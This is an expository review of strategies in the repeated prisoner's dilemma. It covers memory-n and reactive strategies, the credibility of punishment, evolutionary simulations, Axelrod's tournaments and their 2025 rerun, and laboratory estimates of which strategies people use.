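*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) extended Win-Stay Lose-Shift to longer memories, starting from three properties that a robust cooperative strategy should have. The strategy should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation. If all players use it, they should return to mutual cooperation within k + 1 rounds, whatever the history. A player who cooperated while someone else defected should defect for at least the next k rounds.

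These requirements leave essentially one strategy for each k, called all-or-none (AONk). A player using it cooperates if, in each of the last k rounds, either everyone cooperated or everyone defected, and defects otherwise. For two players and k = 1, this is Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

Two AONk players always intend the same move, because both apply the same test to the same record. Their moves differ only if exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). They intend to cooperate whenever that hasn't happened in the last k rounds, so their cooperation rate is

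ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2ε(1 − ε))ᵏ.

Two AONk players cooperate less often as k rises, because each mistake sets off a longer punishment. But longer punishment also deters defection when cooperation is less valuable. A player who defects against AONk gains c once and loses b − c in each of the next k rounds, so defecting brings no net gain if k(b − c) ≥ c. Hilbe and colleagues write this condition as b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k, so b/c must be at least 2 for Win-Stay Lose-Shift (k = 1) and 1.5 for AON2.

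They also checked all 65,536 pure memory-2 strategies with ε = 0.01. For benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10, they found 11 cooperative strategies that are strict equilibria, meaning that any other pure memory-2 strategy would earn less against them. Four were equivalent to AON2, four were equivalent to Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and three were delayed versions of it.

None of the 11 strategies is reactive. They all cooperate after two rounds of mutual defection, but defect after two rounds in which the player cooperated and the co-player defected. The co-player's history is DD in both cases, so a reactive strategy would have to respond the same way in both.

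GTFT cooperates with itself more than any of these repair rules do, at a rate of 98.5% compared with 97.1% for Win-Stay Lose-Shift. But using the player's own history adds an incentive to keep the strategy rather than switch to unconditional cooperation. GTFT provides no such incentive, because a player who always cooperates does as well against it as GTFT itself does. Against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, a player who always cooperates earns only about 0.5, because Win-Stay Lose-Shift then cooperates in only half of all rounds.

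Sun and colleagues found that memory-1 strategies, which also take the player's own last move into account, promote cooperation more effectively than reactive-1 strategies when games are long and errors are rare. In other conditions, reactive-1 strategies do better.

### Whether carrying out the punishment is itself a best reply

A partner's threat to punish deters defection. Unlike the Nash condition, subgame perfection requires that the partner would want to carry out the threat.

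Suppose two TFT players discount future payoffs by δ per round, and player 1 has just defected. Player 2 can follow TFT and retaliate, which starts the alternation and earns player 2 the sequence 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. On the scale of a single round, this is worth (3 − δ)/(1 + δ). Or player 2 can let the defection pass. Player 1, who is copying player 2's last C, cooperates in the next round anyway, so both players go back to earning 2. Retaliating is at least as good only if

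(3 − δ)/(1 + δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≤ 1/3.

With δ = 0.9, retaliating after a deviation is worth 1.11 and forgiving it is worth 2. Cooperating with a TFT player in the first place is a best reply only if δ ≥ c/b = 1/3. Above that threshold, a player does better by forgiving a deviation than by retaliating as TFT requires, so the threat to retaliate is not credible. At exactly δ = 1/3, the two are equally good.

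Kalai and colleagues derive this from a principle they call subgame parity. If two histories leave the co-player with the same strategy for the rest of the game, a player must expect the same payoff after both. A TFT player responds only to the other's last move, so player 1 must expect the same payoff whether player 2 has just cooperated or defected. This gives one condition for when player 1 has just cooperated and another for when player 1 has just defected, and together they fix T and S once R, P and δ are given.

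The two conditions can both hold only if T + S = R + P. This is true in the donation game but not with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so with those payoffs two players using TFT are not in a subgame perfect equilibrium for any δ. When both conditions hold, every sequence of moves is a best reply to TFT after any history. TFT is therefore an equalizer for discounted payoffs at δ = c/b.

The theorem that only constant defection survives small changes in discounting covers any pair of pure strategies in which player 2's is reactive and player 1's can be anything. For a pair that stays subgame perfect while player 1's discount factor varies over a small interval, the proof has four steps:

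1. Take two histories in which player 1 made the same moves but player 2 did not. Player 2 ignores their own past, so their strategy from here on is the same after both.
2. By subgame parity, player 1's discounted payoffs from here on are equal after the two histories. This is true for every discount factor in the interval.
3. Two power series that agree throughout an interval have the same coefficients, so player 1's payoffs are equal round by round. In the prisoner's dilemma all four outcomes give player 1 different payoffs, so the moves must be the same too.
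4. Player 2's moves therefore never influence what happens later. Player 2 has no reason to do anything but defect in every round, and player 1's best reply is to defect as well.

This result applies only to pure strategies, so it is less damaging to generous strategies than it sounds. A player who randomises can adjust to any δ above 1/3. If a player always answers C with C and forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/(δb), the co-player is indifferent after every history, so two such players are always choosing best replies. The forgiveness probability is 0.63 when δ = 0.9, and TFT is the special case in which it is 0. The strategy is still sensitive to discounting, because this probability has to change whenever δ does.

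If players care only about long-run averages, the difficulty disappears for every partner that eventually returns to cooperation. Two GTFT players average 2 after any history, and nobody can average more than 2 against GTFT. These partners are also the ones that keep their payoffs when mistakes are vanishingly rare, because both properties depend on what two players do after cooperation breaks down.

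Rules that use both players' histories can be credible over a wide range of discount factors. After a defection, a Win-Stay Lose-Shift player expects the co-player to defect in the next round, so its best move is to defect too, since cooperating would only prolong the punishment. In the running example, two such players are in subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. For AON2, the minimum δ is about 0.37 because the threatened punishment is longer.

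Contrite TFT is credible whenever the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, whereas TFT is credible only at δ = 1/3. Under Contrite TFT, the punisher earns 3 by retaliating instead of 2 by forgiving, and cooperation resumes in the next round either way. The offender gives up 1 to regain good standing, which is worthwhile if δ ≥ 1/3. Grim Trigger is credible over the same range, since nobody gains by cooperating with a player who will never cooperate again, but a single mistake permanently ends cooperation between two Grim Trigger players.

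## Which strategies spread under imitation and learning

An equilibrium test shows whether a player could gain by abandoning a strategy that everyone else uses, but not how everyone came to use it. Evolutionary models start with players who have arbitrary strategies and tend to copy whoever earns more, while new strategies occasionally appear.

### Tit-for-Tat opens the way for Generous Tit-for-Tat

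In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population that began with equal shares of 100 reactive-1 strategies. Brembs describes the run in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (1996). Ninety-nine strategies were random, and the other was close to TFT, with entries (0.99, 0.01). Each strategy's share then grew or shrank in proportion to its payoff.

Strategies near ALLD spread first, by exploiting players who forgave too much. Once those players were gone, the defectors mostly met each other and earned little, while the few TFT-like players earned well among themselves and took over. A strategy close to GTFT then replaced them. Brembs quotes Nowak and Sigmund's conclusion that TFT's strictness benefits the community but harms TFT players themselves.

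The running example shows why the order matters. The table gives the row player's average payoff when each player makes a mistake with probability 0.01. GTFT here forgives with probability 0.66, which keeps it an equalizer despite the mistakes.

| | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.97 |
| TFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| GTFT | −0.63 | 1.93 | 1.97 |

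Generous Tit-for-Tat (GTFT) can't spread among defectors, because it loses 0.63 per round against each one. Tit-for-Tat (TFT) loses almost nothing to them and earns more than they do once it makes up about 1% of the population. When TFT is common, GTFT can then spread, because it earns 1.93 per round against TFT, while TFT earns 1 against itself. At GTFT's level of forgiveness, defectors earn as much against GTFT players as GTFT players earn against each other, so a population has to be slightly less forgiving to keep defectors out.

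### Cycles of cooperation and defection

The 1992 simulation introduced no new strategies after the start. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, Lorens Imhof and Nowak later added mutation and found that populations cycle indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative phases instead of staying at GTFT.

Baek and colleagues traced a cycle among the four pure reactive-1 strategies in a population of 100 with an error rate of 0.01. At each step, one player died and a copy of another replaced it, with more successful players more likely to be copied. A single TFT player had a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of defectors (ALLD), compared with 1% for a strategy with no advantage. ALLC then replaced TFT because ALLC players don't get caught in retaliation after mistakes, and ALLD replaced ALLC, sometimes after a period of anti-tit-for-tat.

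The population spent 61.9% of the time at ALLD. Leaving ALLD is slow because TFT gains an advantage there only when at least two players use it. By contrast, a single ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players, and so does a single ALLD player among ALLC players.

Allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 increases cooperation when the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is low. In that case, Baek and colleagues found two clusters of common strategies, one near ALLD and one of generous strategies that always return cooperation. The generous cluster breaks down when ALLC-like players become more common by chance and defectors exploit them. It also shrinks as c/b rises. When c/b is high, the pure strategies support slightly more cooperation because mutation produces TFT more quickly with only four strategies to draw from.

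Baek and colleagues also calculated that, when payoffs only slightly influence copying, the reactive-1 strategy that does best is a generous one if c/b is below 1/4 and ALLD if c/b is above 2/5. Between those values, it is an odd strategy that never cooperates after the other player cooperates but occasionally cooperates after a defection.

### How Tit-for-Two-Tat can invade Tit-for-Tat

Without mistakes, TFT and TF2T players always cooperate with each other, so neither strategy has an advantage unless they also meet players using a third. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) uses this effect of other strategies to challenge Axelrod's claim that reciprocal strategies are evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can spread once everyone uses them.

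In the example that Brembs works through, a few players use Suspicious Tit-for-Tat (STFT), which opens with D and then copies the co-player's last move. With the STFT player's move second, the games go as follows:

| Player | Moves against STFT | Payoffs | Normalised payoff, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | CD, DC, CD, DC, … | −1, 3, −1, 3, … | 0.89 |
| TF2T | CD, CC, CC, CC, … | −1, 2, 2, 2, … | 1.70 |

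TFT retaliates against STFT's opening defection, which starts an endless alternation between cooperation and defection. TF2T cooperates despite the defection, and STFT copies that cooperation in round two. If a share s of the population uses STFT, TF2T therefore earns 0.81s more per round than TFT. For other values of δ, the advantage is s(3δ − 1)δ/(1 + δ), which is positive whenever δ exceeds 1/3. Cooperating with TFT is a best reply above the same threshold.

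A different third strategy can reverse the result. Against ALLD, TFT loses 1 point in one round and TF2T loses 1 point in each of two rounds, which gives TFT an advantage of 0.09 when δ = 0.9. TFT also does better than TF2T when the third strategy is an alternator. If STFT and ALLD are both present, TF2T does better than TFT as long as there is at least one STFT player for every nine ALLD players. TF2T's success also gives STFT a chance to spread, because STFT earns 2.1 against TF2T, slightly more than the 2 that TF2T earns against itself.

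Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in this game when future rounds matter enough. For any such strategy, another can play identically against it but do better against some rare third strategy. Brembs notes that Lorberbaum extended the result to random strategies in 1994.

The argument requires two strategies that never behave differently when they meet, so it no longer applies once players make mistakes. A TFT player and a TF2T player respond differently as soon as one of them defects by accident. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that, when mistakes are always possible, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD meets this condition, but TFT does not.

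TF2T can also do well in simulations with few competing strategies. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated ten chosen strategies with Axelrod's payoffs and a 2% error rate. TF2T was the most common, at 19.8% of the population. When it started at 10% of a population and the rest were defectors, it took over in all 50 runs.

The result depends heavily on the list of strategies, which leaves out the alternator, the strategy that exploits TF2T most effectively. Even a player with no memory can exploit TF2T. In the running example, a player who defects at random in one round out of six earns 2.08 against it, because two defections in a row are rare. Li and colleagues also report that strategies with two rounds of memory made up 61% of the population, but this figure combines TF2T with two strategies that aren't reactive.

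### Simulating every reactive strategy

Glynatsi and colleagues avoided choosing strategies by hand. In their simulations, mutation can introduce any reactive-n strategy, with each entry drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Mutations are so rare that the whole population normally uses one strategy, the resident. When a mutant appears, either it replaces the resident or it dies out before the next one arrives. The model therefore needs only the probability that a single mutant takes over:

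φ = 1/(1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ exp(−β[π_M(j) − π_R(j)])),

where i runs from 1 to N − 1 and j from 1 to i. Here π_M(j) and π_R(j) are the average payoffs of mutants and residents when there are j mutants among N players, and β is the strength of selection. If β is 0, payoffs don't matter and φ is 1/N.

Suppose one TFT player appears among 99 constant defectors, with N = 100, β = 1, b = 1, c = 0.5 and no mistakes. The defectors average 0. With j TFT players, each earns 0.5 against each of the j − 1 others, so it averages 0.5(j − 1)/99. The formula gives TFT a 5.4% chance of taking over. A defector who appears among 99 TFT players has a chance of about one in a trillion. An ALLC player among 99 TFT players earns exactly what they earn, so it has the neutral chance of 1%.

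Glynatsi and colleagues used these same values for N, β, b and c as their baseline. They started from a population of defectors and introduced 10⁷ mutants for n = 1 and n = 2, and 2 × 10⁷ for n = 3. In each of 20 independent simulations, they recorded which resident resisted the most mutants. They also varied the cost of cooperation, the strength of selection and the error rate.

The most successful residents met the partner conditions, apart from cooperating slightly less than always after full cooperation. These conditions exclude TF2T.

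Cooperation was high only where partners were common. This is partly because a resident counted as a partner only if it cooperated at least 95% of the time after full cooperation. Other highly cooperative strategies, such as those near ALLC, could also have raised the average, but they evidently did not last long enough.

Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory increased cooperation most when strategies could respond to the order of the co-player's moves. Any benefit was much smaller for counting strategies. In the abstract of their preprint, they make the stronger claim that longer memory does not increase cooperation among counting strategies. In further simulations where players could also respond to their own moves, longer memory again helped, though less for strategies that only count.

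### Why players punish the latest defection more

The evolved reactive-2 strategies tend to have a lower p(CD) than p(DC), so they punish a defection more if it happened in the last round than if it happened two rounds ago. This does not follow from the partner conditions, which limit only the sum of the two probabilities.

Glynatsi and colleagues attribute the difference to how mutants arise. A uniform random draw never produces p(CC) = 1 exactly, so no mutant is a perfect partner. The closest ones have values such as 0.99 and occasionally defect against a fully cooperative co-player. Among these imperfect partners, those that punish immediately resist invasion better.

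### How much of the strategy space partners fill

Random mutants are more likely to land near a large set of strategies than a small one. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore compare the volume of the partners with that of the defector strategies, the equilibria of permanent mutual defection. Each volume is a share of the strategies with the required response to an unbroken history, which is certain cooperation after C's for partners and certain defection after D's for defectors. Applying the equilibrium conditions with c/b = 1/2, the ratio in the baseline simulations, gives these shares:

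| n | Partners | Defectors | Partners per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 6.3% | 7 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 0.1% | about 370 |

Partner strategies become somewhat rarer as memory grows, but defector strategies become rarer much faster. A defector strategy can be an equilibrium only if it returns too little cooperation to make any pattern of cooperation worthwhile for the co-player. Longer histories allow more such patterns, and most random strategies return enough cooperation after at least one of them to make it worthwhile.

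For n = 1, partners fill a larger volume than defectors when c/b is below 1/2. For n = 2, defectors fill a fraction c³/(2b³), which is less than the partners' fraction when c/b is below √3 − 1, or about 0.73. The extra round of memory therefore widens the range of c/b in which partners have the larger volume.

Volume only partly explains the simulated cooperation rates. It affects how often mutation produces a strategy near the partners, but a strategy's payoffs determine whether it takes over and how long it lasts. If mutation doesn't draw entries uniformly, it will also produce strategies in some parts of the space more often than their volume suggests.

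### Adding a memory of one's own moves

Populations usually cooperate more when players can also respond to their own last move, because this allows Win-Stay Lose-Shift. According to Brembs, Nowak and Sigmund ran 40 simulations with memory-1 strategies for *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), and a strategy close to Win-Stay Lose-Shift replaced the TFT-like players in more than 80% of them.

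Baek and colleagues compared populations of reactive strategies with populations of memory-1 strategies. Among the 16 pure memory-1 strategies, at a low cost of cooperation and moderate selection, Win-Stay Lose-Shift made up 26.0% of the long-run population and always-defect (ALLD) 10.9%. At a higher cost, Win-Stay Lose-Shift fell to 7.8% and ALLD rose to 26.6%. When copying depends only slightly on payoffs, a version of Win-Stay Lose-Shift is the most favoured stochastic memory-1 strategy up to a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of about 0.45. Its generous counterpart among reactive strategies is the most favoured only up to about 0.25.

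A cooperative phase dominated by Generous Tit-for-Tat (GTFT) can end when unconditional cooperators (ALLC) accumulate by chance and defectors invade to exploit them. ALLC players do badly among Win-Stay Lose-Shift players, so they are less likely to accumulate there.

Sun and colleagues used a single number, L, to measure the effect of each set of strategies among players who interact on a network. If cooperation in the one-shot game requires b/c to exceed τ, where τ is above 1, then cooperation in the repeated game requires b/c to exceed (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L). When L is above 1, lower values are better for cooperation, and if L is infinite, repetition makes no difference.

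Without mistakes and with infinitely many rounds, L is 5 for pure reactive-1 strategies and 529/239, or about 2.2, for pure memory-1 strategies. On a network where one-shot cooperation requires b/c above 10, repetition lowers the requirement to 3.4 with reactive-1 strategies and 1.9 with memory-1 strategies. L falls as n increases and is always lower for memory-n than for reactive-n strategies.

Mistakes and short games change the comparison between reactive and memory-1 strategies. For pure reactive-1 strategies in an infinitely long game, any positive error rate makes L infinite, so repetition has no effect on cooperation. For pure memory-1 strategies, L stays positive when mistakes are rare. When mistakes are frequent, L becomes negative, which means that repetition makes cooperation harder to achieve, and reactive strategies do better. Reactive strategies also do better when games are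 likely to end soon, because players rarely have enough history for longer memories to be of much use.

Sun and colleagues find that pure strategies generally promote cooperation more than random ones, whereas Baek and colleagues find the opposite for reactive-1 strategies at low cost. The strength of selection may explain part of the disagreement. L describes populations in which payoffs barely influence copying, so all strategies remain almost equally common. GTFT's main advantage is that it can persist for a long time once established, which matters more when selection is stronger.

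### When players have different strategy spaces

These comparisons give everyone in a population the same kind of memory. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) instead pairs players who search different sets of strategies. At each step, one player tries a random new strategy from their own set and switches to it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gain)), where the gain is the change in their payoff. Reactive players draw two cooperation probabilities, and memory-1 players draw four.

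The reactive players often won. The table shows average payoffs over 10⁹ steps with b = 1 and β = 100:

| c | Reactive against memory-1 | Memory-1 against reactive | Two reactive players | Two memory-1 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.566 | 0.559 | 0.538 | 0.664 |
| 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.478 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.091 | 0.114 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

Two memory-1 players earn more together than two reactive players do. But at c = 0.5, a reactive player earns 0.142 against a memory-1 player, while a memory-1 player earns 0.135 against another memory-1 player. If players could choose how much to remember, the smaller memory would therefore spread and leave everyone worse off, which Schmid and colleagues call a "memory dilemma".

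This is consistent with the result that extra information never lowers the payoff of a best reply, because the players here search at random instead of calculating best replies. A smaller strategy space is easier to search, so a random reactive-1 strategy is about 100 times as likely as a random memory-1 strategy to have every entry within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Reactive players therefore find near-constant defection more quickly when cooperation is failing.

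Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing four numbers for every player. When they averaged each reactive player's numbers in pairs, which makes extreme strategies rarer, memory-1 players won at every cost of cooperation. When they instead kept the more extreme number from each pair, reactive players regained their advantage.

The results also depend on the strength of selection, β. With β = 1, players who ignored the past did best in the pairwise contests, and with β = 1,000, memory-1 players won if the cost of cooperation was low enough. Reactive players were therefore most successful at intermediate values of β.

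### Larger populations and more frequent mutation

Many of the simulations above use small populations, rare mutation or both. In August 2026, Nowak showed that these choices can greatly reduce cooperation. He simulated memory-1 and memory-2 strategies in populations of up to 100,000. Each player usually chose one random partner per generation. The player then either copied another player, with a probability that depended on their payoffs, or adopted a random new strategy.

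Payoffs stayed low in many donation games with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.0001. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, memory-1 players reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. In some larger simulations, cooperation stayed high even when the cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) was 0.997.

Nowak ran no simulations limited to reactive strategies, but they are central to his account of the donation game. A defecting phase lasts until mutation produces enough TFT-like players to form a cluster that can invade, so more frequent mutation shortens it. Cooperative phases usually end because random drift makes the reciprocators too lenient. Frequent mutation slows this drift in a large population by maintaining a variety of strategies, but in a population of 100 it makes cooperation break down sooner.

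The outcome also depends on how mutations are drawn and which strategies are allowed. Nowak's mutations often set entries close to 0 or 1, and drawing them uniformly, as Glynatsi and colleagues did, made the process much less efficient. But when he restricted memory-1 players to entries near 0 or 1, they failed to reach the maximum payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. That restricted set contains slightly noisy versions of TFT and Win-Stay Lose-Shift but no strategy that forgives at an intermediate rate, as GTFT does.

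### Players who learn by small steps

In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin replaced imitation with gradual individual learning. Each of 2,500 players has a reactive-1 strategy (p, q) and repeatedly adjusts it slightly in the direction that most increases their average payoff against the whole population. A player's learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the population ends at ALLD if every player has a learning rate of 0.2, but close to GTFT if learning rates vary between 0.01 and 0.39.

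A player gains by raising both p and q if its co-player's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, and by lowering both otherwise. Most players in the random starting population are below this threshold, so learning first drives everyone's forgiveness, q, down to almost 0. Fast learners also lose most of their reciprocity, p, but some slow learners still have high values of p when q is at its lowest, so enough TFT-like players remain to reward cooperation.

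Wolfe and Plotkin prove a sufficient condition for recovery from this unforgiving state, assuming q stays at its minimum. Each player contributes (bs − c)(s + 1) to a sum, where s is the player's degree of reciprocity, and everyone moves towards TFT if the sum is positive. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a TFT player contributes about 1 and a constant defector −0.5, so a population with only these two strategies meets the condition when slightly more than a third of the players use TFT.

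In the full simulation, forgiveness starts to rise again once reciprocity is common. It stops near 1 − c/b, the threshold beyond which cooperating less becomes profitable. The simulated population with varied learning rates left the unforgiving state without first meeting the sufficient condition, so the theorem does not fully explain its recovery.

The distribution of p when a population reached the unforgiving state affected the outcome more than the learning rates after that point. Wolfe and Plotkin switched a population with varied learning rates to a sufficiently low uniform rate at that point, and it still reached GTFT. When they introduced varied rates at the same point into a population that previously had a uniform rate, it still reached ALLD.

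Varied learning rates also help cooperation recover from disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin displaced random groups of players from GTFT in 500 simulations for each type of population. Populations with varied rates always returned to full reciprocity, while those with uniform rates never did. A population with uniform rates did approach GTFT when small random disturbances affected each learning step, although two noisy learners on their own ended in mutual defection.

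## How the strategies have done in tournaments and laboratory games

Tit-for-Tat became famous through two tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran on a computer around 1980. In a tournament, people design the strategies and have to guess what others will enter, whereas in the evolutionary models new strategies appear at random.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported on a first tournament whose entrants were mostly experts in game theory. Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played five games of 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Anatol Rapoport's Tit-for-Tat (TFT), the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504.5 points per game. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600. The runner-up averaged 500.4, Grim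 Trigger 473.4 and the random program 276.3. These figures come from Axelrod's 1984 book, *The evolution of cooperation*.

Many entries lost points by defecting without provocation. One of them, JOSS, played TFT but defected 10% of the time after the co-player cooperated. In one game against TFT, JOSS first defected without provocation in round 6, and the two strategies then took turns defecting. After another unprovoked defection in round 25, both defected for the rest of the game. JOSS finished with 241 points and TFT with 236.

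Nobody entered Tit-for-Two-Tat (TF2T), although Axelrod had sent it to prospective contestants as a sample program. He later calculated that it would have averaged 532 points against the same field, enough to win easily. He concluded that even expert strategists had underestimated the value of forgiveness.

In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) analysed a second tournament, whose 62 entrants could learn from the first. This time the entrants didn't know how long the games would last. Axelrod drew five lengths at random (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used them for every pair. Rapoport was the only person to enter TFT, and he won again, with an average of 434.7 points out of the 453 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered TF2T, which came 24th with 407.8.

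### The programs that exploited Tit-for-Two-Tat

David Gladstein's TESTER was one of two entries that did particular damage to lenient programs. It defected in round one to test the co-player's response. If the co-player ever defected, TESTER cooperated once and then played TFT for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperated in rounds two and three and then defected every other round. TFT retaliated in round two and averaged 452 points against TESTER. TESTER never defected twice in a row against TF2T, so TF2T always cooperated and averaged only 227 points, about 1.5 per round.

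Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER was more cautious. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen rounds, then tried an unprovoked defection. If the co-player did not retaliate, it defected more often. But while its own average score stayed above 2.25 per round, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of rounds. TF2T scored 56 points less against it than TFT did.

TF2T's loss to TESTER, one of 63 opponents, lowered its average score by less than 4 of the 27 points by which it trailed TFT. But other entries behaved in similar ways. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five entries, including TESTER and TRANQUILIZER, explained 96% of the variation in overall scores. In his formula, these two have weights of 0.072 and 0.086. TF2T scored 224.6 points less than TFT against TESTER and 56.0 less against TRANQUILIZER, which accounts for 0.072 × 224.6 + 0.086 × 56.0,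 or about 21 of the 27 points. It scored the same as TFT against the other three.

Neither exploiter did well overall. TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th, because their gains from lenient programs did not make up for their losses when other programs retaliated. In Axelrod's account, some entrants had learned from the first tournament that forgiving strategies do well, while others had learned that forgiving players can be exploited. The second group lowered the first group's scores without benefiting much.

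### Rerunning the second tournament

No copy of the first tournament's code survives. For the second, the Fortran code of the 63 programs survives, but the final code that ran the tournament does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) changed the old programs only as much as modern compilers required, then wrote an interface that lets the Axelrod library call the original functions. Each round, a function receives both players' last moves, their scores so far, the round number and a random number, and returns C or D.

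Axelrod ran his tournament once, although many of the programs made random choices. Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times with the same five game lengths. TFT had the highest average score and won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won 31%, so it might have won the original contest with different random numbers. It plays much like TFT but can break out of alternating or mutual defection, and it stops cooperating with co-players who seem random or very uncooperative.

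The ranking stayed mostly the same. Forty of the 63 programs moved, usually by one to three places, and TF2T again finished outside the top 15. TESTER and Danny Champion's program moved the most, with TESTER rising from 46th to 36th and Champion's program falling from second to 12th. Champion's code did not reset a counter between games. Knight and colleagues corrected this but could not determine whether the error had affected the 1980 result.

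They also changed the field and added noise, meaning a small chance that a player's move is reversed:

| Tournament | How TFT did |
|---|---|
| Original field | Won 63% of runs |
| One newer strategy added | Won 85% of tournaments |
| Two added | Won 72% |
| Three added | Won 61% |
| Four added | Won 75% |
| Strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament added | 4th |
| All 272 available strategies | Outside the top 16 |
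| Original field with 1% noise | Outside the top 10 |

Knight and colleagues tried every possible choice of one to four newcomers from 209 newer strategies, and Maynard Smith's TF2T won none of the nearly 79 million resulting tournaments.

Slightly generous strategies did better. When the Stewart and Plotkin strategies were added to the tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first. GTFT came third with 2.819 points per round, just ahead of TFT with 2.812. This version of GTFT forgave a third of defections, the most that a reactive-1 partner can forgive with Axelrod's payoffs.

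With 1% noise, average cooperation in the original field fell from 75% to 65%. TFT cooperated in 70% of rounds and the winner in only 61%. Knight and colleagues note that this test is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have written different programs if they had expected mistakes. In the field of 272 strategies, computer-trained ones took most of the top places, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th.

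These results suggest that the 1980 field was unusually favourable to TFT. Entrants had read about TFT's first win, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* draws a similar conclusion from a study of 195 strategies. Those that had excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against more varied opponents.

### A tournament of every reactive strategy

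Kretz avoided having to choose entrants by including every pure strategy with a given memory length and every possible set of opening moves. After all the strategies had played each other, he removed those that scored below average, recalculated the scores among the remaining strategies, and repeated this until they all scored the same. He did this for 17 sets of payoffs, including T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which is the running example with 1 added to each payoff.

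With one round of memory, ALLD scored highest in the full field of eight strategies, but TFT was the last survivor in the elimination when each strategy also played a copy of itself. Without those games, ALLD won the elimination too.

With two rounds of memory, the field had 128 strategies. The highest scorer in the full field cooperated in round one, copied the co-player's first move in round two, and from then on cooperated only if the co-player had just switched from cooperating to defecting. The elimination left delayed TFT and a version of TF2T that immediately punishes a defection in the first round. When strategies did not play against copies of themselves, the survivors were delayed TFT, TF2T, and a version of TFT that always cooperates in the first two rounds.

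TF2T faced no alternators here, an advantage it lacked in 1980. They were absent because an alternator has to remember its own last move, so it isn't a reactive strategy. No reactive player can alternate against TF2T either, because TF2T would keep cooperating and the player would soon have the same history in every round.

The result also depended on the payoffs. When T was raised from 4 to 5, which gives the payoffs Axelrod used, the surviving strategy opened with D and later cooperated only when the co-player had just started defecting. Kretz therefore advises anyone modeling a real situation with the prisoner's dilemma to check whether the conclusions hold for other payoffs.

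### A laboratory game with mistakes

In most experiments, people choose a move in each round rather than submit a program, so researchers have to infer their strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues ran 18 sessions with 384 participants at Harvard in 2009 and 2010. Each game continued with probability 7/8 after every round and lasted about eight rounds on average. Participants played between about 8 and 12 games, depending on the session, and never met the same partner twice. They earned an average of $22.

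Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, so the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. In the main sessions the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Participants learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's. For b/c = 4, the researchers also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and sessions without errors.

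At b/c = 1.5, where ALLD is the only equilibrium, participants cooperated in 32% of rounds, compared with 49% to 61% at the higher ratios. Most of the increase came between 1.5 and 2. In 2016, Camerer and colleagues reported a replication of the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues that found a significant effect in the same direction.

### Estimating strategies from choices

Few people follow any simple rule exactly, so the estimates have to allow for lapses. Fudenberg and colleagues used a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette had introduced in 2011:

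1. List the candidate strategies. There were 20 here, including all the familiar ones, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and an alternator.
2. For each participant and each candidate, count the choices that differ from what the candidate would have done after the same history.
3. Assume that everyone departs from their strategy with the same probability λ. If a candidate disagrees with k of a participant's N choices, the probability of those choices under that candidate is λᵏ(1 − λ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.
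4. Weight these probabilities by the candidates' unknown shares of the population and add them up for each participant. Then find the shares and the λ that make all the participants' choices together most likely.

Suppose a participant makes 32 choices, of which two conflict with TF2T and six with TFT. With λ = 0.09, about the estimate for b/c = 4 with an error rate of 1/8, those choices are (0.91/0.09)⁴, or about 10,000, times as likely under TF2T as under TFT. So a few differences are enough to tell two strategies apart, if the games produce histories in which the strategies prescribe different choices. The computer's errors help produce such histories. If two people cooperate throughout a game, their choices fit TFT, TF2T and ALLC equally well.

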